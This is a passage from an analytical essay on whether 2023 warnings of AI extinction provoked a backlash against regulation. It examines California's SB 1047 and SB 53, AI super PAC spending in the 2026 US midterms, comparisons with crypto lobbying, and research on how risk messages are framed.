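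The charge that severe risks drew attention away from present harms fits particular institutions better. Three of the four roundtables on risk at Bletchley dealt with catastrophic or related dangers. Britain's AISI did not work on bias, and the International AI Safety Report stopped covering it in 2026. In Europe, a dispute over rules for the most powerful models nearly defeated the whole AI Act in November 2023, including its protections against discrimination. A body founded to study severe risks will naturally concentrate on them, so the fair complaint is that governments founded few comparable bodies for present harms.

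### From SB 1047 to the campaign groups

Weiss-Blatt gives two examples to support the third charge. The first is the EU's AI Act, whose lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, later said, "The regulatory bar maybe has been set too high." This is a poor example, because Mazzini's draft came out in 2021, before the 2023 surge, and the rules the EU has since postponed are the older ones for high-risk uses. California's SB 1047 is a better example. Its liability rules surprised academics and the founders of small companies, who formed a coalition against the bill that outlasted the veto in September 2024.

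In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate refused to block state AI laws, some opponents of SB 1047 launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm had fought the bill, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It also aims to punish lawmakers who push state rules, according to an earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

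The catastrophic-risk laws influenced the network's choice of opponents. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reports that many of its backers despised Scott Wiener for SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. Its main target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, which he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally.

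But the industry was divided. Public First, a rival network that wants binding rules for frontier developers, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. OpenAI's leadership was also split. In September 2026, the company asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements while its president was funding the campaign for light ones.

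### What the money bought in November 2026

| Network | Main backers | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost in the South Carolina Senate race and in House races in Montana and North Carolina; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won, including Wiener; its Republicans mostly lost |
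| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All the candidates they opposed lost |

By Gage's count, groups wanting stronger rules outspent the industry's side by about 1.6 to 1, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Stan gives a total of $79 million from another tracker. The industry also avoided close contests. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive one was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

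Most of these results follow party lines, so they are weaker evidence of a triumph for the safety side than they appear. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. The two groups' combined record of 11 wins out of 11 also counts Jon Husted's defeat in Ohio twice. If support for AI safety had been a large advantage in itself, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

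Many voters also never saw an argument about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centers, and opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided few votes outside such local contests.

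The election still bears on the claim that the alarm provoked a backlash, because a campaign group gets much of its power from politicians' fear of it. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money, and thinks a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act could pass early in 2027. Lori Trahan, that bill's Democratic sponsor, goes further and reads the result as a vote for AI guardrails, though she has an obvious interest in that reading (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). At the least, three years after the warnings, politicians had more reason to fear being too close to AI companies than regulating them too strictly.

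### Extinction warnings or the cost of the rules

Industries that nobody accuses of endangering humanity also spend heavily to avoid regulation. Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to support its allies and oppose its critics in both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent about $170 million in the 2026 elections, more than twice as much as all the AI groups together. About $64 million of the crypto money went to a failed effort to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Fairshake advertised a success rate of roughly 92 percent, but White found that it had won all 74 races with a clear or likely favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

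Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) places AI donors in the same tradition as oil and drug companies. These donors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups. AI laws that don't mention extinction have also met resistance, including lawsuits over Colorado's discrimination law.

California offers a closer comparison. SB 53 names much the same catastrophes as SB 1047 but requires much less of companies, and Newsom signed it. The lighter requirements may not be the only reason, since he had an expert report by then. Still, the fact that he signed it suggests that SB 1047's requirements mattered more than the fears behind it.

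Those fears did affect the cost, though. A legislator worried about homemade biological weapons has a reason to make Meta answer for what strangers do with a modified copy of its model, while one worried about biased hiring software does not. Provisions of that kind drew opposition from academics and open-model developers who might have stayed out of a dispute over paperwork. The opposition could also continue after the costly provisions were gone. Platformer reported that in spring 2026 Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that mostly required safety measures and transparency.

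The claim that alarm provoked a backlash is therefore partly right about SB 1047 but wrong about regulation in general. The bill united scattered opponents and made its sponsor a target, but well-funded opposition would almost certainly have appeared anyway once states began passing laws that cost AI companies money. That opposition did not stop states from trying to regulate AI. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

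### The wording of 2023

A warning can be broadly right but poorly framed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They find that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health, which they tested on 1,063 people, raise concern more. However, several of them work for campaigning organizations, and agreeing with a message is much easier than acting on it. Still, the 2026 election fits their argument, since the AI issue that moved the most votes was local data centers.

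Extinction may still have been the right subject for some audiences in 2023. Rishi Sunak could found a testing institute without a mass movement behind him, and a warning about chatbots and loneliness would probably not have led him to ask for early access to models. Warnings about extinction were less suited to voters, and to Republican officials who associated them with Biden. The accidents and hacking results of 2026 do not show whether a calmer warning would have worked as well, because no government heard one from the same people at the same time.
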